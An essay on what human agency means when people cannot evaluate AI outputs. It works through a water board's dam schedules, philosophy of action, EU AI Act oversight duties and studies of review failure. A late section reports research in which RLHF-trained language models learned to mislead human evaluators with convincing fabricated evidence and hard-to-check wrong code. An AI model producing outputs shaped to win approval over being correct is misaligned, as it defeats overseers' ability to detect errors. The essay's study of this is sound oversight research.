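# What human agency means when people cannot evaluate AI outputs

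## Agency, control and evaluation: the terms and an example

Human agency is people's capacity to act for reasons and so bring about what they intend. People have always exercised it partly through tools and other people, and they now exercise some of it through AI systems. Someone states what she wants, the system produces a plan, program or diagnosis, and she accepts it or sends it back. People often say that humans stay in charge because they can check what the system produces, but this does not explain what happens to their agency when they cannot.

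Suppose a regional water board asks an AI system for a plan to operate its dams, and no engineer on the board's staff can reproduce the system's reasoning. The members read the plan, ask some questions and vote to adopt it. The board seems to have decided how to operate the dams, but we can reasonably ask how much of the deciding its members did. The board might have or lack agency, autonomy, control or responsibility here, and these are easy to confuse.

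The question is now a practical one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, found that leading AI systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. It also found that AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The figure had been under ten minutes a year earlier, so by October it is probably at least half an hour. The same systems still failed at some tasks that look easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, describes how a person gives such an agent an end goal and some constraints, and the agent works out the means. It adds that the more independently the agent does this, the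 less human control or oversight there is. The person then has to decide whether to use a finished product that she did not make.

### What it is to act

Philosophers usually start from an account of action that goes back to two works. One is Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the one that asks for the person's reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it ties intention to something other people can ask. A man sawing a plank can say why he is sawing it. If someone asks why he is making a squeaky noise with the saw, he may reply that he didn't know he was, and then the question, in Anscombe's sense, does not apply. He is doing one thing, which is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" and unintentional under the description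 "making a squeaky noise".

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has poisoned the source and told him so. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to refill the supply, and refills the supply to poison the people inside. Each later description gives an intention behind what the earlier ones describe. He doesn't intend the shadow his arm throws on the rockery or the rhythm the pump clicks out. In a variant, the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care and was only doing his job. That is no reason for poisoning anyone, so by the test of the "Why?" question he does not seem to poison them intentionally. Anscombe then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are. A similar question could arise if a water board knew that its plan would dry out a marsh but said that it only wanted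 a dependable supply.

She also holds that a person who does one thing in order to bring about another must treat the admission "but if I do this, that won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. For example, a board cannot adopt a plan in order to prevent floods while agreeing that the plan will not prevent them. A harder and important question is how much more a person needs to believe, or to know, about the link between her action and her goal.

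Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) added the claim that reasons explain actions by causing them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man called Larry goes to Gus the barber. On Davidson's account, Larry's reason is a pair of mental states: he wants a haircut, and he believes that he can get one from Gus. This pair causes him to go. Larry may have had other reasons available. Perhaps he also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, something has to make that true, and Davidson's answer is that only the first pair caused him to go.

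According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception of agency consists of what Anscombe and Davidson agree on, despite their many differences. On this conception, a being has agency if it has the capacity to act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Intentional action is more basic than action in general, because something you do unintentionally counts as an action only if it derives from something you do intentionally. For example, if you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is also your action.

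Some philosophers who disagree with the standard conception hold that a person can start an action spontaneously, for no reason at all. Others want a less demanding notion of agency that would include very simple organisms. The standard conception suits the water board better than either view, because the worry about the board is whether its members are bringing about what they intend.

### Autonomy, control and responsibility

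Autonomy is self-government, which requires more than agency does. A person must be competent to judge and act, and must have values that are their own. Suppose a woman has sincerely resolved to give up smoking but walks to the shop at midnight for cigarettes. She acts for a reason she could explain, but she isn't governing herself that night. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained this difference through the structure of the will. People have desires about their desires, and this woman wants not to be moved by her desire to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares people in her position to a political leader who holds office but has no real power to make decisions.

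Writers on AI use "autonomy" in another sense. Chai and Railton list it among the capacities of an agent, meaning that the agent can represent, plan, decide and learn more or less without external control or intervention. Autonomy in this sense describes how a system runs, and a robot vacuum cleaner can have a little of it.

A person controls an outcome when it depends on what she wants or decides, in a way that she can use. Suppose a dam operator turns a wheel that used to open a sluice gate. Nobody told her that the wheel came loose and that a float now opens the gate whenever the water rises. She turns the wheel intentionally and for a good reason, and on wet days the gate opens, but she doesn't control it because its opening no longer depends on what she decides.

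One of Davidson's examples shows why the words "in a way that she can use" are needed. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. What happened depended on what he wanted, but he did not choose it and could not have used that dependence to control what happened. This is a difficult case for the causal theory, because the right sort of want and belief caused the movement, yet there was no action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to repair the theory. One requires the movement to stay sensitive to circumstances. A man who lets go on purpose would let go differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, but the unnerved climber would not. Frankfurt makes a similar proposal, which looks at whether the person's behaviour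 is guided while it is happening and gives less weight to what came before it.

Responsibility, in the sense of being open to praise or blame, usually follows agency. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, draws on Anscombe's book to explain that "My hand flinched" works as an excuse because a flinch is not an intentional action. But a person can be responsible for something they did not do intentionally. Suppose the man with the saw is cutting up one of Smith's planks and does not know it is Smith's. He isn't cutting up Smith's plank intentionally, but he may still be to blame if he should have known whose it was. A person can also act intentionally without being fully responsible. A child of three who hides her mother's keys to keep her at home is acting for a reason, but nobody blames her as they would blame an adult.

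### Four things that people call checking

A shopkeeper gets her tax return back from her accountant. Before signing it, she could work out the tax herself from the receipts. She could read the accountant's worksheet and check whether each line follows from the ones above it. She could test the result, for instance by checking whether the totals agree with her bank statements, as they should if the return is right. Or she could consider that the accountant is competent, has no motive to cheat, and has got it right for the past ten years.

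People call all of these checking, and any of them might give the shopkeeper a decent reason to sign. She examines the return when she redoes the work, follows the reasoning or tests the result, but when she judges the source she examines the accountant instead. If the accountant makes a mistake for the first time this year, a shopkeeper who judges only the source will reach the same verdict on the faulty return as she would have reached on a correct one. Evaluation, in the sense that matters for the water board, means telling good outputs from bad ones by their merits. Redoing, following and testing are ways of doing that. Judging the source is a different activity, though it may be sensible and may even be right more often than evaluation would be.

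The ways of evaluating an output require different amounts of skill, time and understanding. Redoing the work takes the skill and time that the person may have hoped to save. Following the reasoning takes less, and many people can check each step of a mathematical proof they could never have found. Testing may require no understanding. Anyone can find out whether a key fits a lock by trying it, but they learn only about the locks they try.

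Evaluation also has to be accurate enough for the decision, and at minimum better than chance. An engineer who picks the better of two release plans 55 times in 100 meets that minimum. That may be enough if the worse plan would generate slightly less hydropower, but the board needs much more accurate evaluation if the worse plan would flood a town.

### The water board's four decisions

The board's engineers cannot redo the system's work, and they cannot follow its reasoning because it combines more forecasts, reservoir levels and demands than anyone could retrace. They can only test the result and judge the source, and how much they can learn from testing depends on what the board is deciding. The members can always vote no, but they can know more about some plans than others when they vote.

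Case A is today's water release. The system recommends how much water to let through the gates between morning and evening. By evening the gauges show whether the river stayed below its flood mark and whether the reservoir ended at the level the board wanted. If the recommendation was bad, the board finds out within the day and can do something else tomorrow. However, the result arrives after the members have had to decide. They can use each evening's reading to check that day's release. When they accept the next recommendation because of a year of such readings, they are treating the readings as evidence about the source.

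Case B is a schedule that sets how full to keep each reservoir in each season for the next thirty years. Its main purpose is to cope with a flood of a size that comes once in two hundred years on average. In ordinary years a good schedule and a bad one can look alike. If every year carries the same 1-in-200 chance, independently of the others, the chance that no such flood comes in thirty years is 0.995 to the power of 30, or about 86 per cent. So the members will most likely never see the event they adopted the schedule for. If the flood does come, they will learn how good the schedule was by living through it. The engineers can run the schedule against simulated floods, which is a real test, but its value depends on how well the simulation matches the river.

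In case C the schedule comes with a machine-checked proof that it has a stated safety property. The property might be that the water behind the upper dam never rises above the top of the dam as long as the inflow stays below a certain rate. The system writes out the proof in steps so small that a simple program, a proof checker, can confirm that each one follows from those before it. The engineers can read the statement of the property but not the proof, which may run to millions of steps, so only a program has checked the reasoning. The proof also starts from a mathematical model of the dams and the river. It does not show that the real inflow will stay below that rate or that the farms downstream will get their water.

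In case D, the schedule takes water from farms to preserve wetlands. To separate this difficulty from the one in case B, assume that the engineers can forecast the effects perfectly. In dry summers the farms will get a fifth less water than they do now, and the marshes at the river's mouth will stay wet through the breeding season. One board member grew up on a farm and another has spent thirty years counting birds. They could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the schedule is a good one. The schedule sets a rate of exchange between lost crops and surviving marsh, even if nobody on the board has considered what that rate should be.

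## The argument that agency requires the ability to evaluate

The worry about the water board's vote is easier to test when it is set out as an argument with numbered premises.

1. What a delegate produces expresses a person's agency only if she accepts it.
2. Her acceptance counts only if she would have refused the output had it been bad.
3. Her refusal can depend on the output's quality in this way only if she can evaluate the output.
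4. People cannot evaluate some of the outputs of AI systems.

It follows that those outputs do not express the agency of the people who accept them. The first three premises make up the evaluation-based account, the view that people exercise agency through an AI system only if they can evaluate what it produces. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion still allows that people can exercise agency in accepting an output. The board members act intentionally when they vote to adopt the thirty-year schedule (case B), and they can say why they did it. But if the argument is sound, they lack agency over the schedule itself, including the levels it sets for each reservoir in each season.

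### What an approval says about quality

Premise 2 is still too loose. A member who votes against everything would have refused a bad schedule, and a member who tosses a coin would have refused it half the time, but neither is responding to how good the schedule is. To make the premise exact, let h be the share of bad outputs that a reviewer flags, and let f be the share of good outputs that she flags by mistake. The member who votes against everything has h = f = 1, the one who tosses a coin has h = f = 0.5, and one who signs everything has h = f = 0.

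Suppose that 10 of every 100 schedules are bad. A reviewer with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 approves 1 of the 10 bad schedules and 81 of the 90 good ones, so about 1.2 per cent of what she approves is bad. The coin-tosser approves 5 bad schedules and 45 good ones. Ten per cent of those are bad, exactly as if nobody had looked. In general, if b is the share of all outputs that are bad, the share of approved outputs that are bad is

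b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

When h equals f, the terms for the reviewer cancel and the result is b, so her approval gives no information about quality. The exception is when both are 1, because she then approves nothing. If h is lower than f, her approval is evidence of lower quality.

So premise 2 requires at least that h be greater than f, and for a serious decision it requires more. Suppose that adopting a bad schedule does harm L, refusing a good one does harm C, and refusing a bad one does no harm. Compared with approving everything, a reviewer prevents bhL of harm on average and causes (1 − b)fC. Her review therefore reduces harm only if h/f is greater than (1 − b)C/(bL). If one schedule in a hundred is bad, and adopting a bad one does fifty times as much harm as refusing a good one, then h has to be about twice f. A reviewer with h = 0.6 and f = 0.4 does better than chance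 but still leaves the board with worse results than approving everything would. The threshold also rises as systems improve, because b falls. This is awkward for the evaluation-based account, since the board may have to choose between schedules that depend on its own judgement and schedules that are better.

A single value of h can also mislead. An engineer might catch nearly every schedule that leaves too little water in the river in August but almost none that would mishandle a two-hundred-year flood. In case B, only the ability to catch the second kind matters much. In case D, where the schedule takes water from farms to preserve wetlands, h is undefined until somebody settles which schedules count as bad, and the board members disagree about that.

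### Guidance and reasons

Premise 2 has its roots in the philosophy of action. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Frankfurt argued that a movement is a person's action if it happens under her guidance. Guided behaviour adjusts to compensate for whatever would otherwise throw it off course, and the person makes these adjustments herself, whereas her pupils widen in the dark without her guidance. She can guide a movement without adjusting anything. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill and who never touches the controls because he is happy with its speed and direction. The car is still under his guidance because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. By the same reasoning, a water board that has never refused a recommendation may still be guiding its dams,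 so counting its refusals will not settle whether it is.

If somebody paints over the driver's windscreen, the brake and the steering wheel still work, and he is as willing as ever to use them, but he can no longer tell when he should. This is the idea behind premise 3. Frankfurt was writing about people's movements and the vehicles they drive, though, and applying his account to a document that something else has written takes a further step.

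An older example of Frankfurt's, from 1969, challenges premise 2. A man called Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones seems fully responsible, though he could not have done anything else. In a water board version, the chair has a device that will make a certain member vote yes if she is about to vote no. She studies the schedule, finds it good and votes yes, so the device stays off. If the schedule had been bad, she would still have voted yes, so her acceptance fails premise 2 as it stands, even though the vote was surely hers.

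Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt cannot keep both his example and his account of guidance. If action requires guidance, Jones does not act when Black takes over, any more than a policeman's baton does. A forced yes would then not be the member's acceptance. Di Nucci also considers a case in which Black grabs the wheel just long enough to make Jones take the right exit, then lets him drive on. It is harder to say that Jones isn't acting in this case.

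A defender of premise 2 can avoid this dispute by using John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's distinction between regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise, and guidance control, which does not. As Fischer writes in *Responsibility and Self Expression*, an agent can be in control of his behaviour without having control over it. In the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012; book first printed in 1998), Fischer and Ravizza say that, to a first approximation, a person has guidance control of an action when it comes from her own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. To test this, we hold fixed the process that actually produced the action and ask how it would have responded to different reasons. The member's vote came from her study of the schedule, and the chair's device played no part in it. Premise 2 should therefore require that her acceptance come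 from a process of her own which, left to run, flags bad outputs more often than good ones. The numbers h and f describe that process.

Fischer and Ravizza's full account requires less than this in one respect. The mechanism behind a person's decision must recognise reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, but it need only lead her to act on some of them. A member's h may be low because she cannot see what is wrong with a schedule, or because she sees the problem but votes yes to get home. In the second case she is in control and we would blame her. Their account therefore gives more support to requiring that people be able to recognise a bad output than to requiring that they would have refused it.

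*The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that existing versions of that theory are problematic and that Anscombe's approach better separates actions from mere movements. Someone who starts from Anscombe might first ask whether the members can say what they are doing and why, which they can do even if they don't know how good the schedule is.

Informed consent supports premise 2 in a different way. A patient's signature does not authorise an operation if she could not understand the form, or if the surgeon never mentioned the main risks and alternatives. She must be able to evaluate the choice, but not the surgeon's workmanship. A violinist deciding on hand surgery with a one-in-twenty risk of a stiff finger, for example, must understand that risk and judge whether it is worth taking, given what playing means to her. She can take the one-in-twenty figure on trust, and she need not be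 able to tell a good suture from a bad one.

### The same idea in law

European Union law contains a partial version of the evaluation-based account. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to disregard, override or reverse an output or stop the system safely.

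The law pairs the power to refuse with some understanding of when to use it, as Frankfurt's example of the driver would suggest. But an overseer could have everything on this list without being able to tell a good output from a bad one. She might know the system's general limits, notice when it behaves oddly and have a stop button within reach, yet h and f could still be equal for a schedule that was wrong about a rare flood. The Act comes closest to requiring evaluation for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

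These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

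Whether a water board in the EU would have to comply depends on what its system does. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to guidelines still in draft, counts a system as high-risk if it predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water. It does not count systems that merely forecast demand or optimise an electricity grid. On that reading, a system that sets flood releases to protect the dams and the people below them is probably high-risk, while one that only divides irrigation water among farms probably isn't.

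Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. They warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined computation gives an automated process only the appearance of oversight. Their example of a useful aid is a car's speedometer, which measures speed better than a driver can judge it. Premise 3 should allow for such aids, because a driver with a speedometer can tell that she is going too fast without knowing how the engine works.

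Some laws may require oversight that nobody can provide. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that lawmakers require people to be present and presume that they can oversee the system. In one of his examples, a hospital buys a tool that detects tumours from correlations between pixels that no human eye can see, so verifying its findings is beyond a clinician's senses. Negligence law often compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, and Htin thinks the burden of verification in this case is effectively infinite.

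Case B supports premise 4 better than this example does. The clinician can sometimes test the finding with a biopsy, even if she cannot see in the image what the tool detected. The members in Case B can check only against simulated two-hundred-year floods.

An opponent may reply that every output can eventually be evaluated, since models of the river will get better and other AI systems may help the engineers use them. This is a good reason not to treat premise 4 as permanent, but the premise only needs to be true of what board members can do by the day they vote. Experiments are needed to find out how often reviewers fail, but the premise does not depend on their failing often.

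### Outputs that nobody accepts one by one

Ordinary machines are a problem for premise 1, though it may seem the safest of the four. A householder sets her thermostat to 19 degrees and goes to bed, and at four in the morning the boiler comes on. She has not accepted this and will never know it happened, yet she is heating her house. A water board could likewise tell a system to keep the river below its flood mark overnight and let it move the gates itself. If the system releases water at 3 a.m. and the river stays below the mark, the board seems to have kept it there, although nobody approved the release.

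The defender can say that the householder and the board both accepted the arrangement in advance. We can then apply premise 2 to the arrangement and ask whether they would have ended it if it had been working badly. The householder would have, because she would have woken up cold, and so would the board, provided someone reads the gauges in the morning. This revision seems reasonable, but it no longer requires a person to look at each output and accept or reject it. It also makes the purposes and limits that people set beforehand more important. Some philosophers think people can have control without evaluating a system's outputs if the system is responsive to those purposes.

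### Decisions about people who have no vote

A farmer downstream of the dams has no vote on the schedule, but she, like the person who approves it, can lose something when nobody can tell her what drives it. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) explains this loss with a causal account of opacity. An AI system is opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Grasping such an explanation means knowing what caused the outcome and how the outcome would differ if the causes were different. For example, if better references would have got me the job, with the rest of my application unchanged, then my poor references help explain why I didn't get it.

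Vaassen's main example is an imaginary algorithm, GOV-1, that uses a questionnaire to select candidates for every government job. Vaassen assumes that no team of humans or rival algorithm would choose better, that people trust GOV-1, that the government answers for its mistakes, and that applicants can ask for a decision by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student who hopes to work for the government cannot tell whether to spend her evenings on an extra mathematics course or in the student union. She also cannot weigh that career against having a family or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what the career would require. Vaassen argues that opaque decisions like these stop people from shaping their lives by their own goals, even if the decisions are accurate and fair. They also reduce people's responsibility for what happens to them, because they weaken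 the link between what people intend and what they get.

This argument is separate from the numbered one. Even if the student has excellent evidence that GOV-1 chooses well, it does not help her, because she needs to know which changes in her own conduct would change the result. A dependable rule would be enough for the farmer. For example, she might know that if the upper reservoir is less than half full on the first of May, she will get a fifth less water that summer. She can then decide between barley and an orchard, even if no one can tell whether the schedule as a whole is a good one.

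Such rules are often easier to obtain than a full account of the system. Vaassen points out that people can look for them by recording how outputs change with inputs, without examining the system's inner workings. They run a real risk of mistaking a correlation for a cause, and an explanation that names the smallest change needed may be useless to someone who cannot make that change. Publishing the rules can also make them less reliable. If GOV-1 favours people who joined a debating club, students will join to get the job, and membership will become a weaker sign of their ability to argue.

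Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle but argues that the lack of an explanation can sometimes be justified. He challenges the view that leaving important decisions unexplained threatens people's autonomy and so attacks their dignity. He reinterprets that view's criteria concerning agency, justification and norms, and derives a more flexible demand for transparency from them. Vaassen would probably agree with part of this, since he says that transparency should not be pursued regardless of the consequences. If Lara is right, a water board might be entitled to adopt an opaque schedule that protects a town much better than any other, but the farmer would still be less able to plan her life. Because that loss remains even if it is justified, Lara's reply does not affect the conclusion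 of the numbered argument.

### Patients, passengers and clients

A woman flies to Lisbon for her sister's wedding. She cannot tell a good landing approach from a dangerous one, and for most mistakes a pilot could make, her h and f are both close to zero. Patients are in much the same position with surgeons, and clients with lawyers. If premises 2 and 3 show that the schedule does not express the board's agency, they also seem to show that this woman did not get herself to the wedding, which is hard to believe.

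Vaassen reports two related objections to demands for transparency. London (2019) points out that patients, practitioners and researchers do not fully understand how many common medical treatments work. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) observe that we rely on judges and committees without knowing much about how their brains work. These are good objections to demanding a complete explanation, but the evaluation-based account does not require one. A doctor can know from trials that a drug works without knowing why, and other lawyers can examine a judge's written reasons without knowing how her brain produced them. The passenger is a harder case because she can neither explain the landing nor evaluate it.

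A defender could accept the result and say that we exercise less agency through experts than we like to think. This is partly right, since a patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best has decided less than one who compares two operations and chooses. But if we say that we exercise less agency in every flight and every operation, the conclusion about the water board is no longer very alarming, because it describes something sensible people do every week.

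The defender would do better to ask what exactly the passenger brought about. She wanted to be in Lisbon and would notice at once if the plane landed in Oslo, so her h for the destination is close to one. Going to Lisbon expresses her agency, while the angle of descent expresses the pilot's. Similarly, a client who wants to leave her house to her niece can check that the will names the niece, though she cannot judge whether it would survive a challenge in court. This answer suits the passenger because she can easily check what she cares about most. It helps the board in case B much less, because protection from a rare flood matters most there and the members cannot evaluate it.

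The defender can add that other people can evaluate the flying. Examiners test pilots, inspectors look at the planes, and investigators find out why crashes happen. If an airline's pilots were dangerous, a regulator would probably ground it and the woman could not buy a ticket. So her boarding the plane does depend on the quality of the flying, through what these people know. This saves premise 2 but changes premise 3, which now requires only that somebody be able to evaluate the output. Premise 4 must then be about outputs that no person can evaluate. If only the board's own engineers cannot judge the schedule, the board can hire better ones, but if nobody can judge it, the board's members are relying on a chain of people none of whom has checked it.

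The argument depends on whether that chain has to end in a person's evaluation of the output. An opponent will say it needn't, because a record can make acceptance depend on quality even when nobody can assess the individual performance. Passengers and regulators rely heavily on safety records in this way. If the board's system had been bad, its record would have been bad, and the board would have dropped it. That is a judgement about the source, and whether people exercise agency when they defer to a source they have good reason to trust is a question for theories of trust in experts. But the reply requires a record that tests the system on the kind of task in question. The board soon has one for the daily releases in case A. For the schedule in case B, it may have ten years of well-kept reservoirs without a large flood, which wouldn't show how well the schedule handles one.

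## How evaluation fails as AI systems become more capable

Premise 4 is that people cannot evaluate some AI outputs. This can happen because the reviewer doesn't know enough, because there is more work than she can read, because the result comes too late or never, or because the system's training favoured outputs that win approval over outputs that are good. A water board might face all four problems at once, but they have different remedies. Hiring a better engineer helps with a lack of knowledge, but the board would still have to wait for a two-hundred-year flood to see the result.

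### Not knowing enough

In cases A and B, the daily release and the thirty-year schedule, the board's engineers can neither redo the system's work nor follow its reasoning. People in this position often rely on surface signs. An engineer who can't follow a flood model may doubt the rest of a report after noticing that it mixes up its units. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that academic reviewers have long relied on such signs, taking clear prose for clear thought and a thorough description for a thorough method. This did little harm when writing well was hard. Now that AI systems can produce competent prose on demand, Kostakos thinks reviewers should mostly ignore the writing. A board may likewise now have to stop treating a tidy report as even weak evidence of a careful engineer.

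Reviewers who know a subject well can still recognise bad work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each question went to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

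This suggests that these reviewers have a high h, the share of bad outputs that a reviewer flags, though the evidence comes from only two papers. We can't tell their f, the share of good outputs that a reviewer flags by mistake, because neither paper was good, and a reviewer who rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. The reviewers also knew that an AI agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were unusually well prepared, since they had spent months on the same questions. Grading at this depth takes days, which is one reason the study covers so few papers.

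Ordinary reviewing is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. AI-written papers can't explain the 2014 result, so reviewers' limits are an old problem, though more capable systems could make it worse. The agents in the 2026 study made mistakes that an expert could see, such as testing ideas on small, hand-picked datasets. A better system would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but its remaining mistakes would tend to be harder to find.

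### More work than anyone can read

A reviewer may be able to judge any one output but not all of them. Suppose the system in case A sends a new recommendation for each gate every ten minutes, or 144 a day per gate. An engineer who needs half an hour to assess each one properly could get through 16 in an eight-hour shift.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar measurements from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of new pull requests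 as written by AI.

The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If we multiply these shares by the growth in volume, people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

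It is less clear whether the loss of review harmed the code. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The data would fit if much of the lost review had never caught anything important, if automated reviewers caught the same problems, or if the harm has not yet appeared. The study also covers only one company, which did not limit its spending on AI tools.

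The overload came partly from the company's choice of target, which counted merged pull requests. A manager could meet it without anybody reading them carefully. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review as well, and deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review. The water board can evaluate its thirty-year schedule more easily, because it needs only one and can take a year to study it. An academic conference cannot control how many submissions it receives. Kostakos points out that a single author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a subcommittee can read in a round of reviewing.

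In case C a program reads the proof for the engineers, so the difficulty moves to whether they understand what it has checked.

### Results that come late or never

Case B would be hard even for excellent engineers with plenty of time. The members will probably never see the flood for which they adopted the schedule, so they can't use the result to correct their decision. They also can't use it to learn how good their judgement is, which may matter more in the long run. By contrast, an engineer in case A who sees the gauges every evening can discover that she is too nervous about rain.

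Organisations can also place a check too late in a process. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a request for confirmation is useless if it appears after the payment has gone through or the message has gone out. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what an agent does, but only 6 clearly described where someone could step in, and 2 described how to recover from a mistake. They did not choose a representative sample, and firms may have controls that they don't publish, so these figures reflect documentation more than practice. Shi and DiFranzo recommend putting checks before serious changes that are hard to reverse, rather than at every step, because people who get constant prompts start approving out of habit. On that advice, the board's engineers should look at a large release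 before the gates open and could leave small adjustments to the monthly report.

Sometimes people cannot evaluate a decision because the model that made it has been replaced. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes an experiment with credit data in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to turn a refusal into an approval. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the refusal or account for it using the new model's explanation. A bank can face this problem without changing anything itself, because the model's supplier updates it. A water board could face it too, in the twentieth year of its schedule. If water came over the top of the dam after the supplier had replaced the system several times, investigators might be unable to establish why the schedule had kept the reservoir so full.

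### Outputs shaped to win approval

A reviewer's mistakes do more damage when training has rewarded the system for outputs that cause them. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If people rate certain wrong answers highly, this process can favour those answers.

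*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test. It used two small models with about seven billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, during which they could run their own tests. Training raised people's approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy.

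After training, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one version of the reading task, from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent in another, and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programs. Since h is one minus this share, the students' h for programs fell from about 0.70 to 0.52. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so laziness doesn't explain the fall. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few simple tests that the students wrote. In the reading task, the trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing.

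Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct instead of to win approval, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came largely from what the training rewarded. Developers can often apply this fix to programs, by running enough tests to reward correctness directly. It is harder to apply in case B, because nobody can reward a schedule for handling a large flood well until they know that it does, and a simulation is only a partial substitute. The experiment is now two years old and used weak models and short time limits. For programs, it also replaced human approval with whether the program passed the two simplest tests available. It shows how the effect can arise, but we can't use its numbers to estimate the effect in current systems.

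Selection can have a similar result without any training. Kirgis and colleagues observe that a developer can submit many AI-generated papers to blind review and announce only the acceptances. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad schedules, and her mistakes are independent. Someone who sends her twenty bad ones has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one past her.

Approval can also be a poor measure of quality when every forecast is right. In case D, the schedule takes water from farms to preserve wetlands. If the system's training rewarded summaries that earlier boards voted for, its summaries might begin with nesting birds for one board and crop yields for another. Both boards might then adopt a schedule that they would have rejected if it had been described more plainly. But even a plain description, or more knowledge and time, would not settle the members' disagreement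 over whether farms or wetlands should get the water.

### When review does harm

A reviewer who often misses errors may seem harmless as long as she catches some. But she can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Let e be the system's error rate, and let r be the chance that the reviewer's own replacement is right. Out of all the outputs, she flags a share e·h that are wrong and puts right a fraction r of those. She also flags a share (1 − e)·f that were right, and spoils a fraction 1 − r of those. Her review therefore changes accuracy by

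e·h·r − (1 − e)·f·(1 − r).

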